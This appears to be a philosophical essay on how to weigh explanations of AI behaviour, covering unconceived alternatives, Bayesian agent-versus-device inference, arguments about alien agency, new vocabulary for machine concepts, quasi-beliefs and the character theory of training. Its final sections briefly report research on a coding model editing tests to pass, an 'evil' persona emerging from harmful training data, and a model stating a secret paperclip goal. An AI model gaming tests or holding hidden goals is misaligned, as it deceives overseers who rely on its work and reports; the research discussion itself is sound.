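Other critics say that Stanford's history shows the failures of individual scientists, and that a scientific community might succeed where each member fails. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011) considers two replies to this criticism, rejects both, and concludes that Stanford hasn't shown that currently accepted theories are likely to have plausible unconceived alternatives.

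### Whether a young field would have found the rivals

In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén asks when failing to find a rival to a theory is good evidence that there isn't one. Someone who has never seen a pink elephant has good reason to think there are none only if she would probably have seen one if there were any. Likewise, failing to find a rival theory is good evidence that none exists only if we would probably have found one if it did. Dellsén works out how the probabilities combine.

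Take 100 successful theories, of which 20 have no equally well-supported rival and 80 have one. If scientists discover 90% of the rivals that exist, they find 72 and miss 8. That leaves 28 theories without a known rival, and 20 of these really have none, or about 71%. In general, if p is the share of theories that have no such rival and s is the share of existing rivals that scientists find, the result is

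1 / (1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1)).

Dellsén uses this against Stanford. Even if most theories have serious rivals, we can trust the ones for which scientists would probably have found a rival by now if one existed. But the same calculation is discouraging for a field that has hardly started looking. If scientists had found rivals for only 30% of the 80 theories that have them, 76 theories would have no known rival, and only 20 of those would really have none. That is 26%, barely above the 20% we started with.

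Nobody can measure s for explanations of AI behaviour, but Dellsén lists four things that affect it. The first is the subject, because rival theories are harder to think of when the right theory is alien to everyday thinking. Language models could well be such a subject, since our words for motives come from explaining people and animals.

How long researchers have had to look for explanations also matters. Computer scientists have used the word "agent" for decades, yet Wooldridge and Jennings complained in 1995 that it had no single accepted definition, and *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) still finds no consensus. Researchers have had much less time with language models that use tools, and new models keep replacing the ones they have studied. Explanations by desire and habit are ancient and have survived a great deal of testing, but almost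 all of that testing was on people and animals.

Dellsén's other two factors are the size and skill of the research community and its openness to alternatives. The community studying AI is growing, although extra researchers help less if they all start from the same few categories. The field does better on openness, since some alignment researchers explicitly advise against settling on basic categories yet. Overall, the best reply to Stanford supports trusting old, well-examined theories, but it gives researchers little reason to think their present list of explanations for language models is complete.

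### Agents and devices

A method for weighing explanations can rely on an incomplete list of them without anyone noticing. Many such methods use Bayes' rule, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, illustrates it with a factory that makes 6,000 can openers a day, 5,000 on a new machine and 1,000 on an old one. The new machine has a defect rate of 1% and the old one 3%. The new machine therefore makes 50 defective can openers a day and the old one 30, so the probability that a defective can opener came from the new machine is 50/80, or 5/8.

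The calculation combines the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, called its prior, with the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, called its likelihood. It also relies on there being only two machines.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) introduces a way to use Bayes' rule to choose between explaining a system by a goal and explaining it mechanically. The paper calls a system a device when describing it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent when describing it by what it tries to achieve. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is about as easy to describe either way. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in Go, just reacts to each position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list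 of its weights.

To compare the two kinds of explanation, they average over many possible devices and many possible agents. Each class starts with half the probability, so the priors cancel and leave

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on the kind of square in front of it and its own last move. There are 24 combinations of these, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. At each step it takes one of the best moves with some fixed probability and a worse one otherwise. The researchers average over all values of that probability, so the class includes both consistent and erratic agents.

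The table gives each result as minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability. A lower number means a better fit, and each extra point means the path is about 2.7 times less probable.

| Path | Device | Agent | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
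| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heading for one balloon, then another, if agents keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if agents can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Most of these verdicts agree with common sense. Taking the slow route to the blue balloon still counts as goal-seeking because the balloon is hard to reach, and a system without that goal would be unlikely to get there.

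The conclusion about the wall-following path deserves more suspicion. Orseau and colleagues say that an observer might think the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that a rule such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes the path better. They may well be right, since a wish to avoid walls wouldn't determine which way the triangle turns. But all four goals in their experiment were balloons, so their method never compared the rule with that wish.

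The path that changes direction midway shows that omitting a possibility can reverse the conclusion. If agents have to keep one goal, the device explanation makes the path about a trillion times more probable than the agent explanation does. If agents can switch goals, the agent explanation makes the path more probable, by an even larger factor. Orseau and colleagues knew to allow for switching because earlier research had shown that people often change goals partway. Someone without that knowledge would have been almost certain, wrongly, that the path came from a device.

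The verdict on the random path also depends on an omission. The device explanation gets a probability of 0.92, but a hypothesis that gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 138.6, better than either explanation. If we add this hypothesis on equal terms, it gets about 95% and the device explanation drops to about 5%. A defender can say that something moving at random is a kind of device, so the original verdict was correct. Even so, a reader can't tell from the 0.92 that both explanations did worse than chance. Orseau and colleagues do point out that random behaviour is hard to explain in either way, and they print the scores that show it.

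All this follows from their assumption that one of the two classes, "and nothing else", explains each path. If the probabilities of two explanations must add up to 1, one of them gets at least half, even if both fit badly.

### Twenty moves

In an invented example, a language model does 20 small jobs. In each job, it finds two documents that disagree and changes one to match the other. Each of these choices is called a move.

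Under the agent hypothesis, the model is trying to please the user, and each move it made had a probability of 0.6. Under the device hypothesis, the model reacts to the order in which it opened the documents, and each move had a probability of 0.5. Over 20 moves, the whole sequence is (0.6/0.5)²⁰, or about 38, times as probable under the agent hypothesis. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the agent hypothesis ends up with a probability of about 97%.

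Now someone proposes a third hypothesis, that the model is in an unfamiliar state that makes it change whichever document is easier to change. This hypothesis gives each observed move a probability of 0.9, so it makes the sequence (0.9/0.6)²⁰, or about 3,300, times more probable than the agent hypothesis does. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, the probability of the agent hypothesis falls from 97% to about 0.03%, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

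Before anyone thought of the third hypothesis, the researchers could have noticed that the model was much more consistent than the agent hypothesis predicted. Each job offered two choices, so a move with a probability of 0.6 was always the more likely one. If the agent hypothesis were true, the model should have made the more likely choice in about 12 of the 20 jobs. It made that choice in all 20, which would have a chance of about 1 in 27,000 under that hypothesis.

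This check uses absolute fit, meaning how well a hypothesis agrees with the evidence without comparing it to a rival. The probability of the exact sequence is a poor measure of this, because every possible sequence has a probability of about one in a million under the device hypothesis. The number of likelier choices is a better measure, since under the agent hypothesis numbers near 12 are common and 20 is extremely rare. Under the third hypothesis we should expect about 18, and 20 out of 20 wouldn't be surprising, since it has a probability of 12%.

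Comparing the agent hypothesis with random guessing would not have suggested that an explanation was missing, since 0.6 is better than the 0.5 we would get by guessing. The entropy measure of goal-directedness relies on this comparison, so a system can score high on it even when an explanation is missing.

We can infer from poor absolute fit that something is missing, but not what. Here the researchers might only need to raise 0.6 to 0.95 and conclude that the model is very determined to please. The method in *Agents and Devices* would make this correction automatically, because it averages over agents of every degree of determination. The explanation would then fit but might still be wrong. To find out, the researchers would need jobs in which the document that is easier to change is the one the user wants left alone.

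Tests of absolute fit have other limits. Researchers who check enough different counts will find a strange one by chance, so they should choose the counts before they look at the results. A hypothesis can also fit perfectly when there is a better one that nobody has thought of. Newton's mechanics, for example, fit most of what anyone could measure for a long time. Checking absolute fit can therefore give us a reason to keep looking for a better hypothesis, but it can't guarantee that none exists.

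Gomez's experiments produced a warning of this kind. Gemini 3.5 Flash responded to the policy and the reporting tool in ways that neither a goal nor a habit would have led anyone to expect. Yet a researcher who asked only whether a goal or a habit explained the responses better would still get an answer.

### Reserving probability for "none of these"

If the list may be incomplete, it seems sensible to add "none of these" to it. Lipton suggested this in reply to van Fraassen, because the longer list is certain to contain the truth. Abner Shimony called this entry the catchall hypothesis. Salmon thinks realistic uses of Bayes' rule need a catchall. His example is the nineteenth-century dispute about light, in which the particle and wave theories were incompatible but could both have been false.

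But Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood for every entry on the list. We can estimate how probable the 20 moves would be if the model wanted to please the user, but we can't easily do this for some unspecified other explanation, because one such explanation might make the moves almost certain and another almost impossible.

The result depends heavily on the likelihood we assign to "none of these". Suppose we give it a prior of 10% and divide the other 90% equally between the agent and device hypotheses. If we assume that "none of these" gives each observed move a probability of 0.5, as a coin would, then its own probability falls from 10% to about 0.6% after 20 moves. If we assume 0.9 instead, it rises to about 99.9%. The evidence doesn't determine which figure to use. Researchers who chose 0.5 could believe they had allowed for unknown explanations when in practice they had ruled them out.

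Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version of their method that would solve this in principle. Its class of devices, based on a proposal by Ray Solomonoff, includes every rule a computer program could follow and gives shorter programs more weight. If a computable process produced the behaviour, the average over these programs would soon predict it almost as well as the correct program. So the class has a definite likelihood and leaves out no computable explanation.

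Nobody can compute this average, and the practical substitutes again leave some explanations out. The label "device" would also put an unfamiliar state in the same class as a thermostat. It would tell us little more than that no simple goal explained the behaviour, and researchers would still have to find out what did.

It is more practical to state what the number depends on. In the example, 97% is the probability of the agent hypothesis *if* either the agent hypothesis or the device hypothesis is true. A researcher could report that figure together with the count of 20 moves where 12 were expected, which would give readers reason to doubt that either hypothesis is true. They wouldn't know how much to doubt it, but they couldn't learn that from an invented likelihood either.

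### Kuhn's criteria and familiar categories

A new explanation also needs a fair hearing once somebody proposes it. Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, says a good theory should meet five criteria: it should be accurate, consistent with itself and with accepted theories about related things, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in leading to new discoveries. Kuhn thinks these criteria are the shared basis on which scientists choose between theories, but that they are imprecise and often conflict. For example, the oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists who cared about accuracy could reasonably disagree about which success mattered more.

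Consistency with accepted theory is the criterion most likely to protect familiar categories. When Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves, the physics used to explain falling stones, water pumps and the slow drift of clouds required the Earth to stand still. Kuhn says that consistency, taken by itself, clearly favoured the old astronomy. Accuracy didn't favour Copernicus's system either, because it predicted no better than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Kepler would never have done that work without other reasons to prefer a moving Earth.

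For AI systems, the effect of this criterion depends on which accepted theories we count as related. An unnamed state in a neural network doesn't contradict anything psychologists have discovered about people. It would conflict with accepted theory only if we had already assumed that human motives explain language models, which is the question at issue. The new state might also fit well with what engineers know about how networks learn. So consistency doesn't have to favour familiar categories, but it will if researchers treat human psychology as the established theory of AI.

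Simplicity can have a similar effect. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's only in that it needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the rough pattern of the planets' motions. It saved astronomers no work in calculating exact positions, which was their job. Likewise, a motive that is simple to state in English may not be simple in any sense that matters for prediction. A new term also has the disadvantage that people have to learn it. Fruitfulness, by contrast, tends to favour the new category, because a researcher who proposes an unfamiliar state has to look for it in places where nobody had a reason to look before.

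Salmon thinks that judgements of plausibility belong in the prior, where they express a scientist's experience of what kinds of hypothesis tend to succeed. A researcher who distrusts unfamiliar states can therefore give hypotheses about them a low prior and then update on the evidence. In the example of the 20 moves, suppose she gives the third hypothesis a prior of 1 in 1,000 and divides the remainder equally between the other two. After the 20 moves, the third hypothesis still has a probability of about 87%. Leaving it off the list would have amounted to giving it a prior of zero, which no number of moves could have raised.

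## Whether an agency unlike ours could be recognised

A researcher can give an unfamiliar hypothesis a low prior and let the evidence raise it, but only if the hypothesis makes sense. Some philosophers think that one such hypothesis doesn't, namely that a system might be an agent of a kind wholly unlike people and animals. Their argument has four steps:

1. To count something as an agent is to find its behaviour intelligible as done for reasons, and our own standards of what makes sense as a reason are the only ones we have.
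2. If we can't understand a system's behaviour in this way, we have no grounds for calling it an agent.
3. If nothing could ever give us grounds for calling a thing an agent, it makes no sense to suppose that it is one.
4. So it makes no sense to suppose that there are agents wholly unlike us.

The first premise will appeal to interpretivists, who already link having beliefs and desires to being interpretable. The third often goes unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Because of the word "wholly", the argument doesn't apply to an agent that differs from us in many ways but not all.

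### Languages nobody could translate

The best support for the argument is Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Davidson attacked the idea that two groups might have such different systems of concepts that the beliefs and desires of one had no counterpart in the other. He noticed that people who describe such contrasts do so in a single language. Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that Hopi and English could not be matched up, and then used English to convey what some Hopi sentences mean.

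Davidson equated having a system of concepts with having a language, so a wholly alien system would be a language that nobody could translate into ours. He thought that whatever we can't translate isn't a language, which would rule out such a system. But he refused to assume this, because stipulating it wouldn't prove it.

Davidson argued instead that defenders of alien schemes can't say what one would be. If they say it is a set of sentences that fits all possible evidence, he thinks that only means the sentences are true, so an alien scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. But we understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Without any translation, we don't understand what it would mean for the aliens' sentences to be true.

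Small differences between languages might add up to one that we cannot translate. We might be able to translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian correctly.

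Davidson then turns to smaller differences. A ketch and a yawl are similar sailing boats. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, we conclude that he uses the word differently, because we assume he can see what is in front of him. We can't interpret anyone without assuming they are right about most things, a policy philosophers call charity. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from our own.

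This is a powerful argument about speakers, but it restricts theories of AI systems less than it seems to. Davidson allows that one language can have a word with no counterpart in another. We can recognise such a gap because we can translate most of what surrounds it. English has the same kind of gap for the coding agent's unnamed state, but researchers can still explain in English what that state leads the agent to do.

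Davidson also doesn't conclude that all speakers share one set of concepts. He argues that if we can't make sense of saying that conceptual schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same either. So his argument doesn't support assuming in advance that every agent must think as we do.

### Frege's logical aliens

A related argument concerns logic. Some of Gottlob Frege's contemporaries held that the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to work, which would allow other minds to follow other laws. Frege asked what it would be like to meet beings who denied that every object is identical with itself. Conant reconstructs his reply as a dilemma in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (1991). If these beings' judgements conflict with ours, we must already be using logic to recognise the conflict. If their judgements are merely different, the beings no more disagree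 with us than one cow's moo disagrees with another's, and we have no reason to think they are judging anything.

The dilemma seems to apply to action too. Either an alien's reasons count for and against what it does in a sense we recognise, or its movements merely differ from ours and we have no reason to call them actions.

But an agent needs much less to be logical than to have human motives. A system that cared only about making documents agree could reason flawlessly about how to do it. Someone who accepts everything Frege says about logic can still expect to find agents with very strange aims.

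Conant's next step causes trouble for people who want to use the argument to rule things out. If the words "illogical thought" express nothing, then "illogical thought is impossible" expresses nothing either, because the denial of nonsense is also nonsense. Descartes held that God could have made contradictions true, though we can't comprehend this. He compared it to touching a mountain that is too big to put our arms around. Someone who confidently says that thought stops at the limits of logic makes a similar mistake, since she also claims to know something about what lies beyond them. Conant finds a better response in Wittgenstein, who concluded that nobody had yet given a sense to the question of whether illogical thought is possible.

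A critic who accepts this can't claim to have discovered that alien agents are impossible. She can only ask what their defender means, which is a fair question. A researcher can answer it by describing what the system would do in a new situation. Someone can't give that kind of answer if they say that a model might be an agent in a way that no evidence could bear on.

### The lion and the living body

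Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." People often take this to mean that words get their sense from a way of life, and that we share too little of the lion's. Many commentators have complained that the remark looks absurd if taken literally, because a lion that asked for meat would be easy to understand. The example is also awkward for anyone who wants to limit agency to what we can interpret in conversation, since we know that lions act from watching them stalk zebras.

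A commenter with philosophical training appealed to the remark in a discussion under "The Plan", a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Part of Wentworth's plan was to sort out basic confusions about agency. The commenter applauded this but thought a general theory of agency was the wrong thing to look for, and recommended Conant's paper. The commenter held that concepts such as agency and intelligence belong to biological life, and found it hard to imagine recognising intelligence in something that has no wish to avoid death, feed itself or protect a body. The commenter also asked why we would call an alien intelligence "intelligence" if it bore no resemblance to ours.

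The commenter didn't think this required anything supernatural. Normative concepts, such as health or proper function, are those we use to evaluate things. The commenter argued that theorists who try to define them in purely physical terms either tacitly rely on another normative concept or fail to draw distinctions that everyone recognises. A naturalist can instead treat these concepts as basic, as many people treat mathematical ones. This is a respectable position, close to liberal naturalism.

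One reader objected that the commenter was ruling out unwelcome possibilities by insisting that people shouldn't use words in certain ways. The reader pointed out that someone could already connect a chatbot to a robot body, and that the result would be hard to dismiss. The commenter replied that they were trying to find out whether the words meant anything definite when used in these ways.

That is a good aim, but the commenter went further and wrote that anything with a mind and autonomy like ours would probably need a body, a limited lifespan, a childhood and a language. This is plausible for minds *like ours*. To extend the claim to all minds, the commenter had to add that there is no such thing as another kind of intelligence, which was the point in dispute.

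Another participant replied that, on Omohundro's argument, an AI system operating in the physical world would have the drives that the commenter thought AI lacked. The commenter suspected that a system with such drives would be so much like us that it would have to share our values. This is hard to believe, since lions and zebras both want to eat and stay alive, yet lions kill zebras.

The most useful exchange was about where new concepts come from. The same participant pointed out that physicists arrived at the strange concepts of quantum mechanics by studying physical systems, and suggested that people who studied a simulated brain might arrive at equally unexpected ones. The commenter agreed that engineers might build artificial agents and understand every mechanism inside them without a general theory of agency. That understanding still wouldn't explain what agency is, just as a biologist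 can explain how an organism works without explaining what makes it count as alive. Given this concession, researchers can explain an AI system's behaviour with whatever concepts work.

### Octopuses and white cubes

Other writers start from the variety of minds instead of the meaning of the word. In Edge's *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan borrows his title from the philosopher Aaron Sloman. The space includes minds that evolved on Earth, those that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrial minds and every kind of AI that people might build. According to Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman hoped that researchers would study how systems resemble and differ from one another instead of dividing the world into things with minds and things without them. Ball (2026), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, argues that we should stop measuring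 all other minds against the human one, and warns that this comparison encourages people to anthropomorphise AI.

Considering many possible kinds of mind is useful only if an observer can recognise them. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) describes how recognition might work. He is writing about consciousness rather than agency, but he thinks we can talk about another creature's awareness only once we see purpose in its behaviour.

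His first example is the octopus. Divers can follow an octopus, offer it new objects and watch what it does with them, and scientists can study its nervous system. A report commissioned for the British government found with high confidence that octopuses met seven of its eight criteria for sentience. In 2022 Parliament recognised them as sentient, without anyone needing direct access to an octopus's mind.

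In the second example, which is invented, astronauts find a featureless white cube on the Moon. It does nothing, but scientists discover that the heat patterns inside it are a kind of computation. After much study, they find that one process simulates a world of objects and another controls one of those objects. Engineers then manage to put their own object into the simulated world and can watch how the alien agent responds. Shanahan calls this engineering an encounter. It puts people in the same position as the diver with the octopus, though it doesn't settle whether the agent is conscious.

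These cases show why partial overlap is enough for us to recognise an agency unlike ours. The octopus has a very different body and nervous system from ours, and the agent in the cube has no flesh, but both deal with objects in ways that an observer can disturb and test. Once we recognise that much, we can discover how strange the rest is. Defenders of the four-step argument can accept this, since neither agent is wholly alien, but they then have to accept that their argument excludes very little.

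Language models are strange in a different way. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) points out that a model produces its text one token at a time, and that a computer could stop for any length of time between two tokens without changing the result. A cook can't pause like that, because the pan would keep heating. Shanahan doesn't think we can engineer an encounter with a chatbot, even one with tools, because it has no body in a world we share.

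Shanahan is more willing to attribute goals. When an assistant makes a plan and sends real emails to carry it out, he sees little difference between playing a character with goals and having goals, at least within that narrow task. The same seems true of the coding agent. An engineer can test its goals by moving its files, even if that falls short of what Shanahan means by an encounter.

### Facts beyond our concepts

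Thomas Nagel challenged the third premise in a 1974 passage that Shanahan quotes. He argued that thinking about what it is like to be a bat leads us to accept that there are facts no human language can express. If he is right, there could be agents that we would never have grounds to call agents, and our failure to recognise them would not show that they don't exist.

Shanahan disagrees. He imagines something whose behaviour is as complex as that of a whole human society but which remains completely unintelligible, however hard people study it. He argues that the word "conscious" has no use here, so there is no hidden fact about whether the thing is conscious. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that such words have meaning only through what people can observe and share.

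Nagel's defenders can answer with a case in which humans are hard to understand. An octopus could watch a woman sign a mortgage and never grasp what she was doing, yet she would still be acting for a reason. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were the first species able to understand every kind of agent. A follower of Davidson will say that we can describe this case only because we understand mortgages, and that we can't describe the corresponding case in which we are in the octopus's position. That is true, but it is not obvious why the limits of our descriptions should also limit which kinds of agents can exist.

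Nagel's reply therefore gives us a good reason to doubt the third premise, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to explain a particular system. Researchers can't test an explanation that no human could understand, but they can test one that nobody has thought of yet once somebody thinks of it, and they don't need Nagel's reply to do that. The physicists who learned to think in terms of quantum states, for example, started without that concept.

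### A limit on a word

The four-step argument may still show a limit on the use of the word "agency". If a system resembled people and animals in no relevant way, calling it an agent would convey no information, and a different word would be better.

The first premise is about what it takes to count something as an agent, so it doesn't follow that only familiar categories can explain behaviour. People explain many things without counting them as agents. Engineers can predict how a computer virus will spread, and stop it, without deciding whether it has reasons. Likewise, the unnamed state could help explain the coding agent's edits whether or not we call the system an agent.

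Any explanation we accept must be intelligible to us, so a defender could try to extend the argument from agency to explanation. But intelligibility requires only that people be able to learn the new concept and use it consistently. The concept can be one they don't already have, and it need not resemble a desire or a habit.

Davidson usefully warns that a new vocabulary may express old ideas. He imagines an official who orders people to stop talking about emotions and intentions and to talk about states of the body instead. They obey, but the official can't tell from the words alone whether anything has changed, because people may use the new phrases exactly as they used the old ones. A researcher who replaces "the model wants to please the user" with a technical term may similarly have only renamed a desire. If the new term leads to the same predictions as the old one in every case, the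 researcher has not found a new kind of explanation.

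## New categories proposed for AI systems, and how to test them

Researchers have proposed several new categories for explaining language models. Some coin words for concepts that they think machines have and people lack. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", and others explain a chatbot's behaviour as that of a character. Any of these categories could be an old idea under a new name.

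### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines have different concepts. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the program had recognised a general pattern that human players had no concept for. They propose inventing words for machine concepts that people lack, and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

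A useful new word is less detailed than a complete record of a network's calculations, which would be too much for anyone to use, and more specific than "it will give up pieces for a better position", which is too vague to predict many moves. People can also combine it with words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues also think new words guard against wishful thinking. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". An unfamiliar name would have reminded them that the network's concept probably differs from ours.

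The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that were new to people but teachable. They taught these to four grandmasters, all winners of world titles, who then got better at solving positions that called for the concepts. With only four players, practice alone might explain some of the improvement. Researchers can also use a strong chess program to check whether a player's new concept leads to better moves, but they have no similar check when they study motives.

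Hewitt and colleagues teach a language model a new word without changing the model itself. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so they add a list for the new word and adjust it until the model responds to the word as in the training examples. When a request doesn't include the word, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

They tried this on Gemma, an open model from Google, with words for three concepts:

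- Length. Gemma never met the length limits in the test, such as 600 to 1,000 words. With a learned word in place of "ensure" in the request, many more answers did.
- Diversity. Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Guessing at random would reach 69% after ten guesses. A learned word for varied answers made success much more likely.
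- Quality as Gemma judges it. The researchers trained a word on the answers that Gemma itself had rated highest and lowest. Asking for "extremely good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", produced answers that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. Asking for "extremely not good" ones produced an average of 3.2.

The researchers learned something about Gemma from the word for quality. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in Gemma's sense, it refused, and refusals were often the answers it rated lowest. But "what Gemma rates highly" is an ordinary English description, and length and diversity are human concepts. The experiments show that a new word can be used to control a model, but they don't show that people need new words to understand it.

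Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They taught a small Gemma model new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, though the word for long answers closed only 36%. The researchers then questioned the model about each word, had a stronger model summarise its replies, and replaced the word in the request with that summary. The English summaries closed 83% of the gap on average, and the one for flattery worked about as well as the new word.

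The result was different for the concept of using the word "like" frequently. The new word closed the whole gap, but the English summary closed only 32% of it. The researchers had originally defined this concept in English, so English can express it even though the summary fell short. One failed translation therefore doesn't rule out a better one.

The researchers taught the model a new word for one-sentence answers, and when they asked it for synonyms, it offered the existing word "lack". Asking the unmodified model for "a lack answer" then cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because its effect is consistent across the two models but unintuitive to people. Both models come from Google, so the second is not a fully independent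 check. A person might also guess that a "lack answer" lacks something, though probably not that it should be so short.

### Whether English is enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen when a system surpasses people at a task, because the system will know things about the task that nobody else does. Some other researchers expect the gap to close as models improve. Mapping every circuit in a network, as others hope to do, may not be enough to understand it. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't adequately understand the worm.

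The more serious objection is that our existing vocabulary is sufficient, since we can always describe an unfamiliar concept at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but they compare it to having to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. They add that without the word "house" we couldn't easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This argument shows that new words are convenient, which is reason enough for a researcher to name a state in a coding agent, though it doesn't establish that any machine concept is impossible to describe in English.

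### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretivists offer the same definition as an account of what beliefs are, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what his new word means.

The prefix "quasi-" sets aside the question of whether an existing category applies, and doesn't add a new one. Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, an announcement of a talk by Chalmers, describes language models as "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are agents in the full sense. Any prediction that follows from a model having quasi-beliefs would also follow from it having beliefs as an interpretivist defines them.

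Leaving open whether machines really have beliefs is still useful. An engineer may want to know whether a coding agent believes it is writing for Linux or Windows, because that affects which commands it will use. If a colleague objects that machines have no beliefs, the engineer can ask what the agent quasi-believes and continue working. But people may slip from "we can leave open whether this is a real belief" to "this isn't a real belief", which needs a separate argument.

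In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. That is fair if they want a theory of belief, but someone predicting an agent's next command can usually put off the decision. Another objection is that the term "quasi-belief" makes models seem more like people than they are. A model may act on a supposed belief in one context and ignore it in another, and the term doesn't show where the resemblance to human belief stops. Chalmers replies that "a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to get a grip", and that models lack quasi-beliefs in areas where they behave inconsistently.

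His reply works, but researchers still have to find out where those areas are. For example, two coding agents might both look for a configuration file in the same folder, one because it has read the project's documentation and the other because it learned the habit in training. They seem to share a quasi-belief until somebody changes the documentation. If the definition covers how the agents would behave in every situation, their quasi-beliefs differed all along, but using the term "quasi-belief" gave researchers no reason to check for the difference.

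### What has the beliefs

Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-beliefs, and here he does propose something new. He thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation and its record, rather than to the trained model or the machines that run it. One model holds many conversations at once, and different machines may produce successive replies in the same conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains his comparison with an online shopping cart, which a customer can fill and return to even though computers around the world share the work of maintaining it.

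Whether we attribute a belief to the model or to the agent in a single conversation affects what we can predict. Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent in one conversation that the invoices have moved. That agent should then look in the new place, while the same model in another conversation should look in the old one. If we attributed the belief to the model, we would have to say it believed both that the invoices had moved and that they hadn't, and we couldn't predict either search. Shared notes would make this harder, because an agent that reads a file written in an earlier conversation carries information from one conversation to another.

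Inconsistent behaviour is a problem for this proposal too. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the objection that neither a running model nor a conversation behaves consistently enough for us to attribute one coherent set of mental states to it. The paper points to characters that models adopt across conversations, such as the helpful Assistant and an "evil" character that researchers found in models trained on certain harmful data, which appears even when no prompt asks for it. A recurring character can explain why unrelated conversations show the same malice, which no single conversation can explain. We may need conversations to predict what an agent knows and characters to predict how it tends to act, in which case neither has to be the single thing we talk to.

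### Characters and the evidence for them

The idea that a language model produces characters is several years old. In 2022 a writer known as Janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that such a model simulates the people and other agents who appear in text, but is not one of them. In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues described a chatbot's behaviour as role play. Marks and colleagues, who do not claim the idea as their own, turned it into a theory of training.

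On their theory, pre-training gives a model a range of possible characters, each with some probability. Further training then acts as evidence about which character the Assistant is. Suppose, in an invented example, that the model starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is careful and a 10% probability that it is slapdash. A careful programmer would edit the tests in 1% of such situations and a slapdash one in 30%. If developers reward one episode of editing the tests, the probability of the slapdash character rises to

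(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 77%.

If the instructions had asked for the edit, both characters would probably have obeyed, so the probability would have stayed at about 10%. This is how the theory explains why a request for insecure code prevents the wider change in behaviour.

The theory also accounts for some odd results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may say that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Researchers also trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. The training included no German replies, but the model answered in German when told to be Pangolin. In another test, they began a sentence about a "secret goal" in Claude Opus 4's reasoning, and the model completed it by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but making paperclips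 is a stock example in stories about dangerous AI.

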